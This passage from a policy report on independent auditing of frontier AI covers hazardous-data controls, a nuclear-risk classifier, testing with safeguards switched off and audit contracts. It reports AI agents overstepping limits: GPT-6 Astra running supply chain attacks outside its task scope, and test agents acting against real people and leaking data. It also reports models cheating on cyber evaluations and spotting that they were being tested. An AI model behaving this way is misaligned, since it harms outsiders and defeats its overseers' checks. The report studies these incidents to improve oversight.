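There is some evidence that data controls work. Bloomfield and colleagues cite two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, which did worse on tasks involving viruses when their developers left out viral data. When some of the same researchers trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, its predictions about those viruses improved. This supports restricting the data, but also shows how someone who obtained the data could undo the restriction. AISI reached a similar conclusion about downloadable protein models, describing filtering in an October 2026 summary as effective and selective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning" (further training).

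The levels would give auditors a more precise claim to check than "we removed dangerous biological data". If a developer claimed "we used no BDL-3 or BDL-4 data", an auditor could test this by comparing the record numbers in the training set with a list of restricted records, without opening any sequences. The check would miss restricted data that the developer had copied under a new name, and would reveal little about whether a model had learnt the same thing from less restricted data. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict how well viruses will do from sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements that the higher levels emphasise. They call the scheme preliminary and say it would need revision if models generalise well from sequences.

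For the most sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend trusted research environments, which give approved users code-to-data access. The weights of any model trained on high-hazard data there would also have to stay inside, so an auditor would need to test the model there. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest storing embeddings instead of raw sequences where possible, but auditors should be as cautious about releasing embeddings as the Brazilian researchers were.

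Restricting data has drawbacks for public health. Bloomfield and colleagues would restrict only a narrow set of newly created data, and would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. An audit rule that treated all virus data as hazardous would hinder vaccine research and add little safety.

### Indicators instead of nuclear secrets

The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, helped Anthropic without giving it classified information. NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment. They then wrote a list, at a classification level Anthropic's staff could see, of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier for conversations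 with Claude. By August 2025, the company had begun using the classifier on a limited share of traffic, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

Testing the classifier was awkward because NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic would not share its users' conversations. They used artificial prompts instead:

1. NNSA supplied example prompts, and Anthropic generated hundreds more from them, some worrying and some harmless.
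2. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent NNSA the results.
3. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores agreed with the expected labels.
4. Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. There were more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

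Anthropic does not state how many of the test prompts were harmless, but the number can be estimated from these figures. If the classifier raised no false alarms, every error was a missed weapons prompt. Errors made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of weapons prompts, so weapons prompts must have been about 73% of the total (3.8 ÷ 5.2). In a set of slightly more than 300, that leaves about 80 harmless prompts. With no false alarms in 80 prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.7%, at 95% confidence.

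In real use, harmless conversations about nuclear topics vastly outnumber attempts to build a bomb. A 3.7% false-alarm rate would mean 37,000 false alarms in every million harmless nuclear conversations. The true rate may be far lower, but the test was too small to show it. Anthropic found false alarms after deployment, when news from the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless.

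The repeated testing and adjustment also make the published score less independent, unless Anthropic held back some prompts for a final test. Better evidence came by accident, when the classifier caught prompts from some of Anthropic's own red teamers who did not know it was running. Anthropic does not say how many such prompts there were.

An outside auditor without a security clearance could rerun the test on new prompts and check how many real conversations the classifier flags. But the auditor could not tell whether NNSA's list leaves out an important warning sign, because judging that requires knowing the secret information behind it. Only NNSA or another cleared body could check that, perhaps by running prompts that it never shows Anthropic and reporting only a single score.

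Similar lists could work for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But if every company builds its classifier from the same list, all the classifiers will share the list's gaps.

### Why auditors want the safeguards off

A refusal does not show that a model lacks dangerous knowledge. Suppose a model answers 60 out of 200 hazardous questions correctly, gets 60 wrong and refuses the other 80. Its score is 30%, but it could have scored anywhere from 30% to 70% if it had answered everything. Auditors therefore could not tell from this score whether the model's knowledge exceeds a danger threshold of 50%.

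An auditor can remove this uncertainty by testing the model without its safeguards. A developer may switch off the classifiers that block dangerous requests, or supply a version of the model that it never trained to refuse, often called a "helpful-only" model. The auditor needs to know which the developer has done, because a model without classifiers may still refuse.

The result matters even if the public never gets this version, because someone might steal the weights or find a prompt that gets past the safeguards. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that generates "universal jailbreaks" against the best-defended systems. These are prompts that defeat a system's defences across many requests. Auditors should still test the finished product separately, because a model with alarming abilities and strong safeguards may be safer to release than a less capable model with weak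 ones.

The developer can give this access through a special account on its own servers, so the weights never leave them. AISI gets it as what it calls a "trusted testing partner". Private auditors would need similar trust, and losing the password to such an account would be serious. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) includes stolen credentials and access that outlasts the evaluation among seven categories of security risk. It recommends giving evaluators only the access they need, for a limited time. Google funded the work and some participants came from developers, but these are ordinary security precautions, and auditors have little reason to object to them.

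### The GPT-6 Astra tests

AISI had this kind of access when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, before the model's public release. The tests ran in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model attacked simulated software projects outside the scope of its task. Supply chain attacks tamper with software that other people rely on.

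| Model | Runs with a completed supply chain attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | None |

Many of these attacks might have failed with the classifiers on, because OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block them. The 29.2% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a customer would see such behaviour. The difference between the models is more informative, if AISI tested all three the same way.

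Part of the difference may come from how the simulation answered questions. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. The older models never asked. A clear "no" might have lowered Astra's rate. But ambiguity cannot be the whole explanation, because Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets when AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

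AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation. The model may have noticed signs that its surroundings were artificial and behaved differently, and more capable models may be better at noticing them. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent inside a test had identified the institute by name and worked out who a human operator was, despite countermeasures.

The test also depended on information from earlier incidents. AISI said this information was valuable for assessing a model, but that finding entirely new kinds of failure was still an urgent, unsolved problem. An auditor should ask developers for their incident records along with the model.

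### Keeping the tests contained

A realistic test can affect people outside it. In July 2026, AISI gave agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters so that the agents would work under the same conditions as a human attacker. According to AISI, its security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through an anonymity network on 28 July, and staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. The agents had acted against real people and organisations. OpenAI counts 19 events, two involving its GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another laboratory's models.

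AISI's instructions had named the networks that the agents could attack and several that they could not. Written limits evidently were not enough. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), made three changes before resuming most of its work around the start of October:

- tighter controls on internet access
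- monitoring of tests while they run
- a reassessment of how it designs the tests and their surroundings.

Testing models without internet access is safer, but the results apply less well to real attackers, who have it. AISI accepted this limitation in its Zero Energy tests, which it published in December. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the simulated network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

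A network misconfiguration in this offline test gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended. Nothing escaped, but because of the extra access, the result no longer shows that the models could have broken in from outside. The network also had no human defenders. Help Net Security reports that the NCSC's deputy technology chief warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any well-defended organisation.

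OpenAI said in August that it would give outside testers recommended security controls for higher-risk evaluations. This is sensible after the July incidents, though OpenAI could end up deciding which auditors are secure enough to examine it. Small auditors may be unable to afford the controls, but they could rent time in a government or university facility that already has them.

### Can anyone judge a redacted report?

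Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a summary or redacted report and give the full version to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. For weapons tests, the redactions may cover the questions, the answers and the names of the graders. The public then sees only a score and has to trust the people who produced it.

There is a strong case for keeping the questions and answers secret, because nobody can withdraw them after publication and developers could train on them. Graders have good reason to stay anonymous if their names would show criminals whom to approach.

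Secrecy can also let a wrong answer key or a careless grader go unnoticed for years if the same few people read every version. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which a reader could not detect from the percentage of tasks completed. AISI has also found that raising the limit on computing power changes a model's measured ability, so two honest auditors using different limits could report different scores for the same model.

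Most of the details a reader needs to spot such problems are not hazardous. AISI disclosed the misconfiguration in Zero Energy and the fact that the safeguards were off without giving attackers any useful instructions, and both details change what the result means.

| Detail | What it tells a reader | Risk of publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, and which safeguards were on | Whether the result applies to the public product | Low |
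| Number of questions and runs | How precise the score is | Low |
| Time and computing budget | Whether the model might do better with more | Low |
| Scores of human experts on the same test | Whether the model's score is high | Low |
| How often independent graders agreed | Whether the scoring is reliable | Low |
| Scores on narrow topics | Where the model is strongest | Often high, because attackers could use them as a guide |
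| Questions, answers and full transcripts | Whether the test and the grading were any good | High for weapons; often temporary for cyber |

Cyber findings are often dangerous only until somebody fixes the software flaw, so an auditor could set a date for publishing more detail. That would not work for most biological or nuclear answers, for which the best substitute for public scrutiny is a second team with permission to read everything. Neither the developer nor the first auditor should choose this team. If it regraded 100 randomly chosen answers and found no mistakes, readers who had not seen the answers could still be fairly confident that the grading error rate was below 3%.

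Regrading would not reveal whether the questions measured the right thing. To judge that, more scientists need to see the test, including some who doubt that models are dangerous. An auditor could show them a few retired or harmless questions in the same style, and let vetted sceptics read the rest under supervision. Secure enclaves can keep a test secret from the developer, but they do not replace this review. If an auditor reports that a model has crossed a danger threshold, or that it is safe, and no independent scientist has read the test, governments should have the finding checked urgently rather than treat it as settled.

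## Audit contracts, legal powers and the auditor's independence

An auditor needs either the developer's consent or a legal power to demand access to read a developer's weapons test or search its training data. Most access so far has been by consent, so a private contract often determines what the auditor can find out and publish. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers usually write a new contract for each assessment, and that the public rarely sees the terms.

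### What an access agreement should settle

The agreement should name the claim under test and list the datasets, logs and model versions that the auditor may examine. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of checking the ones a company prefers, and to adjust the scope when something unexpected comes up. It makes sense to let the auditor add questions freely, but to require the custodian's agreement before the auditor opens another category of dangerous files.

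An auditor's access should also be proportionate to the claim being audited. Brundage and colleagues say an auditor may need model internals, training processes, governance records and staff interviews, among other things. They suggest that an AI system could analyse or summarise information for the auditor when it is too sensitive to share. Fewer people would then read the model's hazardous answers, but the auditor would have to check the summaries against a sample of the originals, particularly if the developer supplied the AI.

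Developers will want to vet the auditor's staff. The contract should limit the grounds for rejecting someone and require written reasons. Otherwise, the developer could keep out well-informed critics. The contract should also specify who supplies the computers. Using the developer's devices makes copying harder but may let the developer watch the auditor work. The rules on phones, notes and logs can follow those for a supervised inspection.

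Before work starts, both sides should name someone to handle emergencies. That person needs to know which hotline to contact and who will secure the file if the auditor comes across suspected CSAM. The contract should set a deadline for telling the other side and anyone at risk if a test escapes its test environment or a model's answer about weapons leaks.

Liability is harder to divide. A developer can agree to pay an auditor's legal costs, and a small non-profit may be unable to work without that promise, but it does not protect the auditor from prosecution. The contract also needs to specify who compensates outsiders if a test damages their computers. The auditor should probably have to pay only if they ignored the agreed security rules.

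A hotline or police force that holds illegal files should be able to stop the audit immediately if anyone mishandles them. The developer may also need to pause the audit during a security emergency, but if only the developer can restart the work, it could use a pause to quietly end an embarrassing audit. An outside arbiter could decide within a few days whether to resume, and the auditor should be free to announce that the work has stopped.

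Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and want the findings to lapse when those conditions change. The developer should therefore have to tell the auditor when it retrains the model or alters a filter.

### Six days at OpenAI

The review of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face shows how such terms work in practice. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe their access in unusual detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July 2026, about two weeks after the attack. They expected to spend two days at OpenAI, which then invited them back twice.

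| Visit | Agent transcripts available | Limit on AI analysis, in tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 285 | 40 million |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | 180 million |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in total | 400 million |

OpenAI chose the first transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts that matched a simple search for agents that had used a particular message board. The researchers also received 1.2 million entries from the board and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems directly.

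The two sets of records let them test whether OpenAI had left anything out. They picked 100 messages from the board at random, looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one, and concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. The check would have exposed a crude deception, but OpenAI supplied both sets of records, so a careful one remained possible. An auditor of training data could do something similar by picking files at random from a developer's download records and looking for them in the dataset.

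OpenAI had requested one of the seven agreed questions. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The reviewers could therefore explain what the agents did, but could not assess whether OpenAI had been careless.

OpenAI had the right to redact what the researchers published, but they secured one exception for a general description of the scope and terms of their work. The private report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public report, and the researchers paraphrased some of the rest. The public report opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. Every audit report should include a statement like this, because otherwise readers cannot tell a trivial redaction from a serious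 one.

OpenAI also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and the researchers made some changes. They stand by their conclusions, but admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. An auditor who hopes to be invited back may soften a report even if nobody formally censors it.

The researchers took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. They needed the models because no human team could have read all the transcripts in six days. But the model that did most of the analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also taken part in the incident. The researchers found mistakes in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. An access agreement should let auditors use an analysis model from another company, running inside the developer's secure environment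 if necessary.

### The September pledges and the November contracts

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

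Reuters' sources said that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this was not true of all its talks. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and decided what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information. Anthropic's distinction between new and established evaluators is awkward for hazardous material, because a new auditor might have the strongest reasons to disagree with the established ones.

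OpenAI announced its first four contracts on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, sets out many of the terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
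| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The work covers one training run, which is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's team of six will stay for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal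 messages and that some can talk only to staff OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

The contracts are useful, but they fall well short of Altman's pledge and have little to do with hazardous datasets. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports OpenAI's statement that access can include training and evaluation data. However, none of the four assessors is assigned to check that data for CSAM or weapons material. Even full employee access would not make it lawful to open CSAM.

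METR's proposals for investigating incidents are a more promising model for this work. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run AI classifiers over training data, for example to count how often similar incidents occurred during training. Investigators could do this through code-to-data access, without reading the files.

### How little hazardous material is enough?

Goyal and colleagues ran experiments with small neural networks as auditors, and their method can be used to decide how much access an audit needs. A researcher tests every combination of internal access, number of queries and network size, then draws lines between the combinations that give equally good results. If a line connects a combination with deep access and few queries to one with shallow access and many queries, the auditor can make up for shallower access by running more queries.

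More queries or parameters cannot always make up for a lack of internal access. When a developer secretly answered a query with the model's response to a different input, a network that saw only the final prediction did no better than chance, however many of either it had. In the lie detection task, Goyal and colleagues scored each network by how often it rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply. The score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and access to that layer.

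Auditors could use the same method to economise on hazardous material too. Goyal and colleagues suggest adding training data and usage logs to their framework, but have not yet done so.

Suppose a developer has 50,000 logged answers to questions about weapons, and an auditor wants to estimate, to within three percentage points at 95% confidence, what share are correct. Experts marking a random sample would need to read about 1.96² × v ÷ 0.03² answers, where v is the variance of each mark (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect). If about 30% of the answers are correct, v is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the experts must read about 900.

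If a grading model first marks all 50,000 answers inside a secure enclave, the experts need to read only enough of them to correct the model's average error. If the experts disagree with its marks on 10% of answers, v is at most 0.10 and they need to read about 430. With 5% disagreement, they need to read about 210, which is less than a quarter of the reading they would do without the model, for an equally precise result.

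This saving applies only when the auditor is estimating an average. If the auditor wants to know whether any of the 50,000 answers would help someone build a weapon, a sample of 210 could easily miss such an answer, so the experts would need to search the most suspicious answers as well.

A substitution that works on one kind of material may fail on another. The lie detectors scored about 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on but 0.67 on new types, and more internal access sometimes made them worse. Auditors should therefore be cautious about using harmless examples to decide how few hazardous ones they need.

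Measuring the trade-off properly also takes more access than the resulting audits would need, because the researcher has to try every combination and know the right answers. For CSAM, only the police or a hotline could do this. Doing it once on an existing collection would be worthwhile if it let many later audits use less access.

### Powers to compel access

Voluntary access depends on the developer's continuing goodwill, which an auditor with a legal power to require access would not need. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

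The United States has few such powers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues note that the definition is too narrow to cover the attack on Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would introduce audit requirements. In the accord signed at the White House in September, AI companies pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but the steps are voluntary, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

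Under Articles 91 and 92 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents about a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many different tasks. It can also evaluate the model if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a risk that could affect the whole Union. For the evaluation, it can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an interface or to its source code. A developer that refuses can face a fine. An auditor cannot use these powers alone, but the Commission could appoint one as an expert.

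Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets outside researchers request data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks that they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can protect the data. If the regulator approves them, the company must provide data for studying risks such as the spread of illegal content. The company can ask the regulator to change the request if access would expose trade secrets or create a serious security weakness, but the regulator decides.

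A vetted researcher might use Article 40 to study the harmful images that Grok posted on X and to get related data that X does not publish. Article 40 is much less likely to give access to the dataset used to train a model, unless that dataset helps to explain a risk on the platform. It does not cover developers that run no service of the required size and type.

| Route | Who chooses the auditor | Does it reach training data? | Does it reach outputs? |
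|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded-evaluator pledges | The developer | If the contract includes it | Usually, though the auditor may not be able to publish all results |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | The Commission | It clearly reaches documents about the data; the article on evaluations does not name the dataset | Yes, by testing the model |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | A national regulator, after the researcher applies | Only if it helps to explain a risk on a covered service | Yes, for content and data on that service |

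These routes can oblige a company to provide data, but none of them exempts the recipient from the criminal law on possessing CSAM. A regulator that approved a request for such material would need to send the auditor's program to a hotline or police force instead of sending the material to the auditor.

The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse required member states to punish possession of abuse material "without right", and its preamble allowed national defences for scientific purposes. A country could therefore give approved auditors a defence, as Britain has started to do for testers. Without such a national law, approval under the Digital Services Act does not give auditors a defence.

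### Promises not to sue

Researchers who have neither a contract nor a legal power usually test models through ordinary accounts. Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that companies' terms of use deter this work, because a researcher who looks for dangerous behaviour can resemble a customer trying to misuse the model. They proposed that a company promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour). An independent body could vet researchers or review suspensions so that the company did not decide who could evaluate it.

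Some companies already protected people who reported conventional security flaws, and Longpre and colleagues wanted the same protection for people who reported harmful outputs. This has not become standard practice. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still asking for "targeted safe harbors", limited to auditors who follow established good practice. The pledges since then have given a few chosen organisations much deeper access, but they do little for academics with ordinary accounts.

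A company can make these promises because they concern its own rights, such as the right to sue over a breach of its terms. Its permission can also affect a criminal case, because hacking laws generally punish unauthorised access and the company can authorise tests of its own systems. But it cannot waive the ban on possessing CSAM. The state prosecutes that offence, so a prosecutor who had made no promise could still charge a tester despite a signed letter from the developer.

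A safe harbour could also mislead testers who take the term too literally, so any company that offers one should state clearly that it doesn't permit them to generate, download or keep CSAM. Safe harbours are most useful for biological, chemical and cyber tests, where the law often allows honest testing and the main risks to testers are a lawsuit or a closed account.

### Can a supervised auditor be independent?

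Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation cannot be truly independent if OpenAI has the final say over much of what the investigators examine. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the point is sound. A developer that chooses the auditor, the files, the interviewees and the redactions could influence the result at every stage, even if it never asks for a false statement. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

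Unrestricted access to hazardous material would be reckless, given the risk of leaks and the harm to victims. Reuters reports that companies also worry that evaluators could take secrets to rivals, and have discussed having staff watch them or barring them from working at two laboratories at once. Restrictions like these need not compromise an auditor's judgement, as long as the staff watching do not tell the company what the auditor is testing.

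A restriction on an auditor can fairly be judged by whom it protects. Keeping a model's answers about weapons out of a report and limiting who can open a file both protect the public, and an auditor can accept both and still reach a harsh conclusion. Letting the company approve which employees an auditor may interview mostly protects the company, because an employee who knew that a CSAM filter had failed could describe the failure without showing anyone an image.

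The ban on publishing results about internal models is harder to defend. Outsiders cannot buy or test such a model, so the auditor may be their only source of information. The main model in the attack on Hugging Face was internal. If Transluce found similar behaviour in an internal model during its pilot, it could report it to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not publish it. The contract should at least let an auditor announce that an unreleased model failed a safety test, without giving details that would help an attacker or a competitor.

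An auditor's independence depends more on who selects them than on who supervises them. An auditor chosen by a public body can be independent even when working in the developer's locked room, whereas the developer's own choice may be cautious despite having complete freedom to publish. This is another reason to prefer that a public authority vet auditors and that the developer be able to object only on specific grounds, such as a conflict of interest.

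Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cautions that embedded evaluation may not achieve much if its findings have little influence on development decisions. A contract could require the developer to answer each serious finding in writing before release. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Reporting that often would also make it harder for a company to wait until a bad result was out of date.

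### Funding, appeals and a second auditor

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. In the long term, Anthropic wants the money to come from pooled or government sources.

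On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on the minimum conditions for independence. They said an AI company should not own or govern its evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any reward depend on the findings. The second condition could be difficult for a large consulting firm that helps its clients use AI to meet.

The EU already has similar rules for the yearly audits that the Digital Services Act requires of very large platforms. The auditor's fee cannot depend on the result, and the auditor cannot sell the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the year before or after it. Brundage and colleagues would add a waiting period for people who move between auditors and AI companies in either direction, and standard terms so that developers cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. Many of Brundage's co-authors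 work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they have an interest in the market growing, but these rules would restrict their employers.

Auditors can refuse the developer's money. METR and Transluce took no payment for their work at OpenAI, though they accepted computing and facilities. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest but makes auditors depend on donors. Critics have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. A compulsory levy on large developers, paid into a common fund, would be better. A public body could then assign auditors and pay for the precautions that hazardous material requires, which small auditors could not otherwise afford.

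A third party must settle disputes between a developer and an auditor. Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but it still belongs to the organisation under examination. An outside arbiter with permission to read the disputed passage would be more credible. Until the arbiter decides, dangerous instructions should stay secret, but the auditor should be able to publish everything else after a fixed period, so that the developer gains nothing by delaying.

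The auditor needs a right of appeal too. A public authority might withdraw the auditor's permission to handle hazardous files after an alleged security lapse, so an honest mistake could put a small organisation out of business. The authority should be able to suspend access immediately, but it should give reasons, and someone who did not make the decision should review it promptly.

Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees the auditors of public companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work. For hazardous material, it could first review the original auditor's programs, logs and totals, then have a second auditor open a small random sample of the files, so that most of them would not need to be viewed again.

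The oversight body should choose which audits to repeat only after the first auditor has finished. If it repeated one audit in five at random, a developer that hid files in five successive audits would have about a two-in-three chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of having at least one of them repeated. The second auditor would also need the right to ask the developer for files the first auditor never received, because repeating the work on the same incomplete dataset would reproduce the same mistake.
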